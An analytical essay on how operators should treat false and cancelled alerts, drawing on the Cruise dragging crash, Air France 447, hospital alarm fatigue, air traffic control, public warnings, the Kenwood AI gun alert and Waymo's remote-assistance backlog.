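On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the lane of a driverless car run by Cruise, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) released a redacted technical review of the collision by Exponent, an engineering consultancy it had hired.

The car had tracked the woman as a pedestrian for more than 35 seconds, including while she crossed its lane. Within a second of the Nissan hitting her, the tracking became intermittent. The car last labelled her a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before it hit her. It began to brake because it detected something in the road ahead, but it was still travelling at 18.6 miles an hour on impact.

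Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid her. It would have had to start braking at the moment she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, objects that the car already had reason to slow down, because it had detected her stopping in traffic and had a camera image of the Nissan hitting her.

The car's collision software then used the object tracks from just before the impact to work out where the car had been hit. The woman was so close to the front of the car that its body hid her from most of the lidar, the laser sensors used for tracking. They could detect only one raised leg. The resulting track put her beside the car, so the software classified the collision as a side impact.

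That made the software rank the collision as less severe. After a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop, but a side impact called for it to pull over into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but because of an error in its map, the software did not accept the spot as a stopping place. The car stood still for less than a tenth of a second, then drove off with the woman underneath, reaching 7.7 miles an hour.

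The car stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact because the woman's body was causing a wheel to slip, and the software treated the slip as a fault in the car. Otherwise the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. One of its cameras had her legs in view throughout.

The pedestrian's label flickered, as in Tempe, but Exponent found that this did not contribute to the pullover. After a collision, Cruise's software treated everything that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian, so switching between non-vehicle labels would not have changed its response. However, the software had the wrong position for her, and a design that handles uncertain labels well can still fail if it relies on an uncertain location.

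Even so, the car's data gave reason to doubt that the way was clear. Someone moving at 5 metres a second covers 1.5 metres in 0.3 seconds. After the last correct label, the woman could have been in front of the car, beside it or underneath it, but she could not have left the area. Koopman argues that the software should have determined where every nearby pedestrian was, including anyone under the car, before the car moved again.

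Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. According to a Cruise employee's notes from interviews about a week later, one of them saw the "ped flung onto hood of AV" and heard the bumps, and another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side". The lawyers who investigated for Cruise could not confirm these accounts because one of the two declined an interview and the other did not reply.

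Cruise employees preparing to meet regulators the next day drafted an explanation that remote staff had labelled the crash a "minor collision", for which pulling over was a permissible response. Even if they did, the label cannot have made the car pull over, because it began to move 1.83 seconds after impact, before the remote staff connected.

Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote help after any collision. In this case, a wait of five or ten seconds would have given someone a chance to see what was under the car. Cruise had reasons to want its cars out of the way quickly, since people had criticised it for leaving them stranded in traffic, but such a short wait hardly adds to congestion. The wait only helps if the car stays put until it receives a definite answer, because otherwise it could drive off when the connection is lost.

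### The stall warning that stopped

An aircraft stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which its wings meet the oncoming air, is too steep and the wings lose much of their lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled at high altitude and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The main account of the accident is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigation authority.

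Ice had blocked the airspeed probes, and the crew lost reliable speed readings. The pilot at the controls repeatedly pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and the pilots did not mention it, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*.

Then the warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. The investigators explained why in an early note, reprinted in ATC Network's *Initial accident investigation report on the Airbus A330-203 flight AF 447*. When the measured speed is below 60 knots, the aircraft's systems treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid, and the stall warning cannot sound without them.

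The rule makes sense on the ground. The sensors are small vanes that line up with the airflow, which at low speed is too weak to hold them steady. In flight, a measured speed below 60 knots means that either the speed reading is wrong or the aircraft is in very serious trouble, and neither justifies silencing the warning.

When the pilot later lowered the nose, the airspeed readings became valid again and the warning came back. The warning was therefore silent while the crew wrongly held the nose up and sounded when they correctly lowered it, so anyone using it as a guide would have learned to keep the nose up.

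Nobody can be sure that this misled them, because they had already failed to respond during the 54 seconds when the warning was working properly. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that they either thought the warnings were spurious or mistook the airframe's shaking for a sign that they were flying too fast. The silence did not cause the stall, but it removed one of the few clues that could have helped them recognise it. According to the magazine Flying, the BEA recommended a review of how stall warnings work at very low airspeeds.

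### Evidence of safety and loss of evidence

A useful test compares how likely a change would be if the danger remained with how likely it would be if the danger were gone. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of danger by the ratio of the first probability to the second. A normal reading from a second, working sensor should therefore lower the estimate, as in the example of the pressurised tank. If a sensor fails for an unrelated reason, the failure is equally likely either way, so the estimate should not change. Some dangers disable the sensor that detects them, and in those cases the loss of signal should raise the estimate.

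In the following invented example, the chance of danger is 30% before the change:

| Change | How often it happens if there is danger | How often if there is none | Chance of danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second working sensor reads normal | 5% | 95% | 2% |
| The sensor fails for an unrelated reason | 5% | 5% | 30% |
| The label keeps switching | 30% | 20% | 39% |
| The sensor stops reporting, as this danger often makes it do | 20% | 5% | 63% |

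Air France 447 belongs in the last row, because the deep stall itself made the measured speed too low for the warning to work. The Cruise collision is similar, since lidar coverage was poorest where a person was in most danger. Tempe is closer to the third row. A label that keeps switching may mean the object does not fit the software's classes well, and a person walking a bicycle across a dark road is harder to classify and more vulnerable than a car.

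A response that was worthwhile before the data failed is usually still worthwhile afterwards, so it should continue until there is evidence of safety or the response itself becomes dangerous. The same applies when an alert's label changes but the expected harm is as high as before.

A changed label does mean less danger when the alert itself came from faulty data, as with the false Nevada earthquake and the missile alerts of 1980. The officers who noticed that the missile counts made no sense were right to trust them less. If an alert rests entirely on a reading that turns out to be false, the probability of danger falls back to the base rate. But if the sensor was working when it raised the alert and only failed later, the original reading is still evidence of danger.

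An operator therefore needs to know both that there is a fault and when it began. The timing can be hard to establish quickly enough. Before the long stall warning began on Air France 447, the crew knew that their speed readings had failed, which gave them some reason to distrust their instruments generally. But the stall warning depended mainly on the angle-of-attack vanes, which were separate from the speed sensors. A display showing which sensors supported the warning might have made this clearer.

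Designers can at least stop a monitor from treating "no data" as "no danger". When the readings behind an alert become invalid, the monitor could keep the alert on the screen, mark it "unverified", and remove it only when valid readings show that conditions are normal. This is a kind of latched alert, although either a person or working sensors could clear it.

### Why most cancellations are still right

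The three accidents are a poor guide to how often label changes mislead people, because investigators don't study the many times a label changes without an accident. Distant objects are hard to identify, so a driverless car will often correct a label as it gets closer. Even in Tempe, "bicycle" was closer to the truth than "vehicle", but the software wrongly discarded the information it already had about the object each time it corrected the label.

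Keeping every alert active would also do harm. Peter Ladkin, in the message Driscoll was answering, raised the familiar risk of rear-end crashes from needless braking, and Uber's record gives this concern some support. In the 18 months before Tempe, its test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of those followed a needless stop.

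In January 2000, a false stall warning sounded just after a Kenya Airways Airbus A310 took off from Abidjan at night. The pilot lowered the nose, which is the correct response to a real stall, and the aircraft flew into the sea, killing 169 people. At low altitude, that response can be fatal if the warning is false. A rule telling pilots to obey every stall warning until it cleared would have helped on Air France 447 but not on this flight.

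The better policy is to handle cancelled alerts according to why they were cancelled. Suppose the invented monitor, whose alerts are real about 1% of the time, cancels 10,000 of them. In 9,000 cases, a second check finds evidence of safety, and it is wrong about 0.05% of the time. In the other 1,000, the monitor loses its data, so the chance of danger stays at about 1%.

| Reason for cancellation | Number | Real dangers among them |
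|---|---|---|
| Evidence of safety | 9,000 | About 5 |
| Lost data | 1,000 | About 10 |
| Total | 10,000 | About 15 |

An operator who trusted every cancellation would be right 99.85% of the time but would leave about 15 dangers unanswered. Responding only to cancellations where the monitor had lost its data would take a tenth of the work of responding to them all, and would catch about 10 of the 15. That is roughly 100 responses for each real danger, the same ratio as for the original alerts, so anyone who thought the original alerts were worth answering should think the same of these cancellations.

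The result depends on how often data are lost. If lost data caused 9,000 of the cancellations instead of 1,000, there would be about 90 real dangers among them. Trusting cancellations would then be a much worse policy, even though it would still be right 99% of the time. A company can find out which situation it is in only if its monitors record the reason for every cancellation.

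## Do false and cancelled alerts make operators respond less?

When a monitor correctly cancels an alert, the operator sees that the alert needed no response. Operators could learn from this to respond less to the next real alert, even though the monitor corrected its own mistake. Laboratory experiments and some records of public warnings suggest that this happens. The evidence about trained operators at work is weaker than the widespread use of the term "alert fatigue" implies, and air traffic controllers in one field study showed no sign of it.

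### Not hearing, not believing and not having time

A nurse may fail to respond to an alert because its sound has become so familiar that it no longer registers, which is sensory desensitisation. The nurse may also hear the alert but decide that it is probably false because nearly all the earlier ones were. This is a rational adjustment to low precision. Or the nurse may believe the alert but be too busy with another patient to come.

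Changing the alert sound may help if nurses have become desensitised to it. It will not help for long if they have correctly learned that 9 alerts in 10 are false, because they will soon learn the same about the new sound. In that case the monitor needs better precision, and telling staff to be more vigilant does not address the cause.

Overload depends on the total number of alerts, including the real ones. Suppose a nurse with two patients hears an alert every four minutes and needs two minutes to deal with each. Alerts take up half the nurse's time even if every one is real, and the hospital needs fewer alerts or more nurses. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* points out that alerts from several patients can also sound at once, so nurses have to choose which to answer.

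False alarms disrupt other work too. In Colcombe's dissertation experiments, people did worse at a tracking task and remembered less when their automated aid raised more false alarms. Audible alerts drew their attention quickly but interfered with whatever else they were doing.

Some well-known failures look more like disbelief than desensitisation. In July 2012, three intruders broke into the Y-12 nuclear facility in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and set off an alert. Security officers ignored it because the site had hundreds of false alarms a month. AHRQ describes a teenager in hospital who received 38 times the correct dose of an antibiotic, largely because colleagues had advised the prescribing doctor to "just ignore the alerts". The doctor had learned to ignore alerts at least partly from colleagues rather than from long exposure.

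### How many false alarms should it take?

A simple model shows how quickly a rational operator should lose faith. Suppose an operator starts out as confident as someone who has seen ten alerts, nine of them real. After *n* more alerts, all false, the estimated chance that the next one is real is

9 / (10 + *n*)

Responding is worthwhile as long as this chance is greater than *C* / *M*, the cost of responding divided by the harm that a response would prevent. If the harm is twice the cost, the operator should stop responding after 8 false alarms in a row. If it is 20 times the cost, the operator should stop after 170, and if it is 1,000 times the cost, after almost 9,000.

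A rational operator would respond to every alert up to that point and then stop. People seem to reduce their responses gradually, like the participants in the container task who matched their response rate to the share of yellow alerts that were real.

*The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (2019) models an authority that decides when to order an evacuation. If the authority gives orders on weak evidence, people who know this have good reason to stay put. The paper suggests that better detection is the best remedy, because an authority with a clearer signal no longer has a reason to order an evacuation when the threat is low. Making each order more burdensome for the authority can also restore trust, but it is wasteful.

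### Threats that are called off

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied false alarms by threatening people with painful shocks and then cancelling the shocks (*Cry Wolf*, 1984). Each false alarm made people trust the warnings less, according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*.

In some of these experiments, the warning had three stages and people had three minutes to protect themselves before the shock. Breznitz reports that most people who protected themselves did so as soon as the first stage began. If operators behave the same way, many will have decided what to do before an upgrade or downgrade arrives, so the credibility of the first alert matters more than the quality of the updates. However, operators with other work may be more inclined to wait.

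The timing of a cancellation probably matters as well. Early cancellation is better because an operator who has not yet got up has wasted almost no effort, whereas a cancellation after an evacuation comes too late to save any.

But quick cancellations also reward people for waiting. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports that 87% of 565,413 alerts in a Kenyan newborn unit lasted 30 seconds or less. A nurse who waited half a minute before reacting to each alert would have avoided responding to most of them. An operator can learn to respond late in this way without believing that the alerts are false.

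People may also doubt the cancellation. In January 2018, an official alert mistakenly warned everyone in Hawaii of an incoming ballistic missile, and the state took 38 minutes to send a correction to their phones. According to UCI News, researchers found that anxiety expressed in Twitter messages rose by 3.4% every 15 minutes until the all-clear and persisted afterwards. Some people did not know whether to believe the official corrections on Twitter. In a later survey described by Nautilus, at least one person said he could never trust the agency again, while others said they would be better prepared next time.

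### Trusting the alert and trusting the silence

Researchers distinguish two kinds of trust in a monitor. Compliance means acting when the monitor raises an alert, and reliance means trusting that all is well when it is silent. Researchers usually predict that false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance, and Wickens and Colcombe say the data tend to support this.

In an experiment by Wiczorek and Meyer, false alarms reduced people's reliance on the monitor's silence as well as their compliance with its alerts. The researchers varied whether the monitor tended towards false alarms or misses, and recorded how often people looked for more information before deciding. When the risk was high, people whose monitor often missed dangers mainly double-checked when it was silent, while people whose monitor raised many false alarms double-checked both when it was silent and when it gave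 an alert.

Double-checking an alert slows the response, but it is sensible when there is time, and it fits the policy of checking first. It would be dangerous for a crew responding to a TCAS advisory.

Nautilus describes an online experiment on seasonal forecasts in which participants had points to spend on protection against extreme seasons over ten rounds. They spent less on protection when the forecasts were prone to false alarms than when they were more accurate. Participants spent more when the forecasts often missed extreme seasons, whether or not there was a warning, because they had stopped trusting forecasts of a safe season.

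A cancellation, like silence from the monitor, indicates that there is no danger. A long run of correct cancellations can therefore make operators comply less with alerts and rely more on cancellations. Both changes are reasonable given the monitor's record, but together they leave operators badly prepared for a real alert that the monitor wrongly cancels.

### What the hospital counts measure

The figure AHRQ cites, 187 warnings per patient per day, comes from *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014). They recorded every alert from 461 patients in five intensive-care units at the University of California, San Francisco, during March 2013. The figure covers only audible alerts. With silent on-screen messages included, the monitors produced 2,558,760 alerts that month, or about 1,250 a day for each occupied bed.

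Small failures to adjust the equipment produced very many alerts. One patient's heart rate averaged 130–135 beats a minute, just above the alert limit of 130. Nobody raised the limit or turned off the repeated messages about the patient's persistent irregular rhythm, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alerts an hour for six days.

Four nurse researchers then reviewed 12,671 audible alerts about abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient with weak electrical signals from the heart accounted for 45% of the alerts. Even if all of that patient's alerts were false, about 80% of the other patients' alerts were false too.

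Precision varied greatly between labels:

| Label | Sound | Alerts | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (chaotic heartbeat) | Three beeps | 158 | 68% |
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | Three beeps | 792 | 33% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (run of fast abnormal beats) | Three beeps | 3,861 | 13% |
| Pause (three seconds without a beat) | Two beeps | 2,239 | 12% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | Two beeps | 4,361 | 5% |
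| Ventricular bradycardia (slow abnormal beats) | Two beeps | 1,260 | 3% |

Overall, 18% of the three-beep alerts were real. More than two-thirds of the fibrillation alerts were real, so a nurse who went by the sound alone would have underrated them. Giving fibrillation alerts their own sound might help more than reducing the total number of alerts by a few per cent, since there were only about five fibrillation alerts a day across all five units.

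Even real alerts often needed no treatment. One patient produced 334 of the 502 real alerts for ventricular tachycardia, and an implanted device ended each of those attacks. Among the other patients, only 12 attacks lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines support drug treatment. All 12 were life-threatening, but they made up about 1 in 300 of the remaining ventricular tachycardia alerts, real and false.

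These numbers give nurses good reason to doubt an alert, but Drew and colleagues counted alerts, not responses, so they do not show that nurses responded more slowly. Their paper opens with a death in 2010, when a monitor gave several low-heart-rate alerts before a patient's heart stopped. Nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them, and a US government agency concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. The staff's failure to recall the alerts is consistent with desensitisation, but they also would not have recalled them if they had been out of earshot.

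AHRQ also cites a newspaper investigation that attributed more than 200 deaths over five years to failures to heed monitors properly. This total is little help in choosing a remedy, because staff can fail to heed an alert when they are desensitised to alerts, don't believe it or are overloaded.

### Does more exposure mean slower responses?

*Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* reports a survey of 70 nurses at a German university hospital that found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. If exposure to alarms increases fatigue, nurses who work more days should report more of it, but the comparison was small enough to miss a moderate difference. The survey also relied on a questionnaire about how nurses feel about alerts, so it did not measure how quickly they respond.

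According to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, researchers generally accept that more alerts mean more fatigue, but they lack evidence on how strong the link is and have not agreed on how to measure fatigue.

Response times would be better evidence. Conklin, Gao and North (*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, 2026) write that false alarms measurably slow the response to real events, citing Bonafide and colleagues (2015) and Drew and colleagues. Drew and colleagues did not time any responses, so their study cannot support this claim, but Bonafide and colleagues studied how long nurses took to respond after alerts that needed no action.

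Even a clear link between past alerts and slow responses would not establish the cause. A nurse whose patients have set off many alerts in the last hour probably has sicker patients and more to do, and might be just as slow if every alert had been real. To separate the effect of distrust from that of overload, researchers would need to vary the share of alerts that are real while keeping the workload the same.

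### Why air traffic controllers may be different

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for a "cry wolf" effect in real traffic. A conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft may soon come closer than the rules allow. The researchers used radar tracks from around 497 alerts at five facilities to work out whether each alert was true, and whether and how soon an aircraft then changed its path.

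In one air traffic control study, 47% of the alerts were false. But facilities with a higher share of false alerts did not have more unanswered true alerts, slower responses or more cases in which aircraft came too close to each other.

If each of the five facilities counts as one data point, the correlation between false-alarm rates and poor responses would have to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A moderate effect could easily have gone undetected.

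A good explanation for the result is that controllers watch the traffic themselves. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, examined radar data and voice recordings for 607 conflict alerts and 178 low-altitude warnings at 22 US facilities. When controllers acted on a conflict, they did so before the alert 67% of the time. In those cases, their response could hardly have depended on trust in the alert. Wickens and colleagues also found that controllers acted before alerts, but the two studies are not fully independent because Wickens commented on the earlier analysis.

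Allendoerfer and colleagues also show why it is risky to treat every unanswered alert as a sign of fatigue. At the facilities handling aircraft en route, controllers did not respond to 62% of conflict alerts or 91% of low-altitude warnings, and none of these cases led to an operational error. About a third of all conflict alerts were so short that either the controller must already have dealt with the problem or it must have resolved itself.

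Finding no errors among a few hundred unanswered conflict alerts is reassuring but not conclusive, because by the 3/*n* rule the error rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100. The FAA commissioned the study after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alerts.

Controllers can often tell why an alert is unnecessary. For example, if a controller has told a climbing aircraft to level off below another one, the computer may still predict a conflict from the climb. Allendoerfer and colleagues call an alert like this, which is valid by the computer's rules but of no use to the controller, a nuisance alert. They estimate that 81–87% of conflict alerts were nuisance alerts. An alert that is unnecessary for an obvious reason probably damages trust less than one with no apparent cause.

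Nurses often have less information for judging an alert. They may be outside the room when it sounds and have to reach the patient before they can look at them. The bedside screens in San Francisco displayed only two of the seven heart signals recorded. In some false alarms for fibrillation, only one signal showed that the heartbeat was normal, and that signal was often not on the screen.

The controllers' alerts were also true much more often, about half the time compared with one in nine for the heart-rhythm alerts. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports far worse precision in West African upper airspace, where experts classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months as false. That is only about one alert a day, too few to overload anyone, so disbelief would be a much more likely reason if those controllers were slow to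 respond to a real conflict alert.

### Tornadoes and bushfires

Public warnings can be nearly as unreliable as hospital monitors. About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, according to Nautilus. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a higher share of warnings were false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12–29% and expected injuries by 14–32%, with other factors held constant. They calculated that false alarms affected casualties about as much as the length of the warning did, so forecasters could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to give longer warnings, or the reverse.

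That looks like people adjusting to low precision, though survey results make this explanation less certain. Researchers questioned more than 4,000 residents of the southeastern United States and found that they were very bad at estimating how often warnings were false. People in areas with many false alarms were still among the most likely to seek shelter.

People cannot adjust rationally to a false-alarm rate they do not know. Some other difference between the areas may explain some of the deaths, or people may take shelter less often than they tell researchers. The casualty figures measure the most important outcome and the surveys come closer to measuring how people respond, but neither settles whether false alarms make people respond less.

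Bushfire CRC's *Warning fatigue is not a myth* summarises Brenda Mackie's research on bushfire warnings in Australia. She found that fatigue reduced people's attention to warnings, but it was highest at the start of the fire season and then fell, so it did not simply build with repetition here either. Mackie linked this pattern to unofficial warnings, such as winter media reports about the coming season, which an agency would miss if it counted only its own warnings.

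### People who supervise AI alerts

There is little evidence from people who supervise AI alerts. Conklin and colleagues consider a submarine technician who has to watch a network of nearly a thousand devices while operating the boat's combat systems. Detected intrusions appear in the same list as notices about outdated printer software, and some alerts never clear because the way the system was installed causes them. The technician learns to ignore the types that are almost always harmless, and eventually treats the whole display as background noise.

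They propose a remedy for overload. Software would estimate how busy the crew is from data such as the submarine's depth, the number of nearby vessels and its recent manoeuvres. When the crew was busy, AI would handle more of the low-value alerts without showing them to the technician. The system would keep the hidden alerts for later audit and regularly require a person to review a sample, so that the technician did not fall into approving whatever the AI decided.

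Conklin and colleagues have not tested the design, and they describe its central claim, that conditions on board predict how well people review alerts, as a hypothesis. The field data they cite cannot show whether people respond poorly because they get too many alerts or because they distrust them, since both problems are present. Security teams reportedly receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, cannot deal with 67% of them, and consider 83% false.

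They also cite a 2025 study of analysts using language models in a working security centre. The analysts used the models to make sense of alerts, not to reach final decisions, and the researchers advised showing evidence instead of recommendations. With that evidence, the analysts would be more like the controllers, who could judge the situation without relying entirely on the alert. This would help with disbelief, but reading the evidence takes time, so it might make overload worse.

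### Does it help to explain a false alarm?

An explanation should help when it gives the operator a reason to expect future alerts to be more reliable. Suppose the operator in the earlier model has seen 20 false alarms, so the estimated chance that the next alert is real has fallen to 9/30, or 30%. If 15 of them came from one broken sensor that an engineer has since replaced, only the other 5 should count, and the estimate rises to 9/15, or 60%. If nobody has fixed the sensor, knowing the cause doesn't make its next alert more believable.

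There is little direct evidence, and most of it concerns public warnings. Dow and Cutter (1998, 2000) suggested that people who understand why a false alarm happened will respond as readily the next time, and that repeated false alarms affect people differently from a single one. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) reports that warnings for hazards with a high share of false alarms become less effective over time at getting people to act in advance. Operators who receive dozens of alerts in a shift may not have time to read an explanation of each one, so explaining recurring faults and telling operators when the cause is fixed would be more practical.

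Even a clear explanation of a false alarm can be ineffective if false alarms keep happening. In July 2020, a crew working on the warning system in Carnation, Washington, accidentally set off the siren that signals a failure of the dam upstream. It sounded for more than 40 minutes, and people trying to flee filled the roads. According to Nautilus, seven more false alarms followed within four years, the last of them after the dam's owner had installed a new system.

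The director of the town's senior centre says the first alarm left the centre better prepared to evacuate. But the mayor says that when he drives to the evacuation site after an alarm, nobody else comes. One resident who tried to escape in 2020 says she would now wait to find out whether the danger is real, although she thinks this is probably the wrong decision.

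## Who checks a changed alert, how fast, and who must be told?

Cancelling a false alarm does little good unless people hear about it before they act on the alert. At Kenwood High School in October 2025, a bag of Doritos triggered a gun alert. Reviewers cancelled it within two minutes, but armed police still came. In San Francisco two months later, driverless cars held up traffic while waiting for staff to respond to their requests.

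### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood

Baltimore County's schools use Omnilert, software that searches security camera images for objects that look like guns. When it flags one, Omnilert's staff look at the image and forward it if they think the object could be a gun. Officials in the school system's safety office then validate the alert and call the police, or cancel it. Other administrators receive the same alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes", according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

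On the evening of 20 October, four students were waiting outside the school for a ride home after football practice.

| Time | Event | Status in the alert system |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends the alert for review | Active |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it | Cancelled |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct | Cancelled |
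| 7:21 pm | The police dispatch officers | Cancelled |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives | Cancelled |

The dispatch time comes from a lawsuit the students filed in November 2026, as described in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*. The students allege that officers, many with guns drawn, ordered all four of them to their knees, then handcuffed and searched them.

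The principal had not seen the cancellation, according to findings by Maryland's inspector general for education, quoted in The Banner, a local news site. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Zooming in like this on a phone could cause someone to overlook the cancellation message. The principal also tried to contact the safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after speaking to police who had already cleared the school grounds.

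The students allege that the principal sent the school's officer a screenshot. A screenshot is a bad way to pass on an alert because it doesn't update when the alert changes. A link to the live alert could have shown the officer that reviewers had cancelled it 11 minutes earlier.

The description of the danger also became more definite as people passed it on, although nobody had found any new evidence. The principal's message said the object "might not" be a weapon, according to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, a summary of reporting by Ars Technica. But the first officer was responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

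Ten of the 15 people who received the original alert worked for the police, as did one of the three who cancelled it. So some of the police knew there was no gun, but the officers on their way to the school apparently did not. The inspector general warned that the school system loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved, according to the television station WMAR.

### How few alerts needed the police

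*What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports the inspector general's finding that Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the school system between November 2023 and November 2025 required anyone to notify the police. At these rates, about 400 of every 10,000 flagged objects would reach the schools, and fewer than 4 would need the police.

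The students' lawyers say that more than 99% of the alerts were false positives. Matthews points out that some of them involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so the software was not necessarily wrong each time. But if fewer than 1% of alerts were true positives, an alert nobody has reviewed is weak grounds for sending armed officers.

The inspector general recommended that the safety office review how many people receive alerts, that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same format, and that school executives and police train twice a year. Investigators could not confirm who attended the original training because nobody produced attendance logs. The school system accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators that November.

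Moving to the app is probably the most useful of these changes, if the alert's status stays on screen when someone enlarges the picture. Training people to look for a message that the display tends to hide is a weaker remedy.

### The missing state

ISA-18.2, an International Society of Automation standard for alarm systems in plants such as refineries, gives each alert a state based mainly on whether the abnormal condition is still present and whether an operator has acknowledged the alert. Process engineers can use these states to describe an alert that ended before everyone noticed it. Acknowledging an alert means that the operator has seen it, not that they have judged it false or fixed the problem.

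| State | Condition still present? | Acknowledged? | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Yes | No | The operator acknowledges the alert and responds |
| Acknowledged | Yes | Yes | The alert stays on display until the condition ends |
| Returned to normal but unacknowledged | No | No | The alert stays on display until the operator acknowledges it |
| Latched | No | Either | The alert stays on until the operator resets it |
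| Shelved | Either | Either | The operator has hidden the alert for a limited time, after which it returns |

Suppose a pump overheats at 2:00 while its operator is away from the screen, and cools down at 2:05. If the alert vanished when the pump cooled, the operator would come back at 2:10 and not know it had overheated. The "returned to normal but unacknowledged" state keeps the event on the screen but makes it look different from an active alert.

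The principal at Kenwood was in roughly this position at 7:17. The alert was over, and the students allege that the system sent a cancellation notice to all the original recipients but that the principal never acknowledged it. Apparently nobody followed up.

The standard's states do not exactly fit the Kenwood alert. A pump alert returns to normal because the temperature falls, but the image at Kenwood looked just as much like a gun after the cancellation as before. The Kenwood alert needed another state, "cancelled by a reviewer", with the reviewer's name and reason attached.

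A plant alert also has a single state for all operators, which works when they share a control room. At Kenwood, 15 people were looking at their own phones, so the system needed to track the alert's state separately for each person. It lacked a state for "cancelled, but this recipient has not acknowledged the cancellation". While any recipient was in that state, the system could have repeated the notice, put "CANCELLED" across the image and prompted the safety office to telephone.

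Latching the alert would have made matters worse, because the original warning would have stayed on the principal's phone for longer. Latching protects against a real danger that the sensors stop detecting, as happened with the stall on Air France 447. Shelving would suit a school play with replica guns, as long as the alerts resumed automatically when the rehearsal ended.

A cancellation has to reach everyone who received the alert because a single person who misses it can restart the response. Suppose each recipient has a 95% chance of noticing a cancellation, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 15 people misses it is

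1 − 0.95¹⁵ = 54%

The chance that at least one person misses the cancellation falls to 23% with 5 recipients. Most people who miss a cancellation do nothing, but the school system has handled thousands of alerts. If 2,000 cancellations each went to 15 people, recipients would miss one about 1,500 times. Even if only 1 in 1,000 of those misses led to a call to the police, armed officers would respond needlessly once or twice.

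Sending alerts to fewer people therefore helps, but it can leave out someone who is needed. A principal may recognise a student or an object that a distant reviewer does not, and may need to lock the doors at once if the gun is real. One compromise is to send the alert immediately to people who have a job to do and hold back the "awareness" copies until the reviewers have decided. At Kenwood, this would have delayed those copies by about two minutes.

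### When cars' questions outran the staff

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a person before they proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. The outage caused a spike in these requests, and the backlog delayed some responses enough to add to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service, directed its cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves.

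Waymo did not disclose how many requests there were or how many people were answering them, but simple arithmetic shows how such a backlog develops. Suppose ten operators each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so that together they clear 20 a minute. If 25 arrive every minute,

backlog = (25 − 20) × minutes elapsed

wait for a new request = backlog / 20

After 20 minutes, 100 requests are waiting and a new one waits five minutes. After an hour, 300 are waiting and the wait is 15 minutes. If arrivals then drop to 15 a minute, the operators need another hour to catch up.

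Delays begin well before requests outnumber answers, because requests tend to arrive in bunches. If they arrive at random and the time to answer varies widely around 30 seconds, standard queueing theory gives

average wait = chance that all ten operators are busy / (20 − requests per minute)

| Requests per minute | Chance that all ten are busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 41% | 6 seconds |
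| 18 | 67% | 20 seconds |
| 19 | 83% | 50 seconds |
| 25 | Almost 100% | Grows by 15 seconds every minute |

A company that keeps its operators busy 95% of the time may look efficient, but even a small rise in requests will overwhelm them.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculates in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests could create spiralling delays, beyond those that a staff shortage would cause. Some of the stopped cars were blocking other Waymo cars. In the example, if each waiting car caused one extra request every 50 minutes by blocking another, about 580 requests would be waiting after an hour instead of 300.

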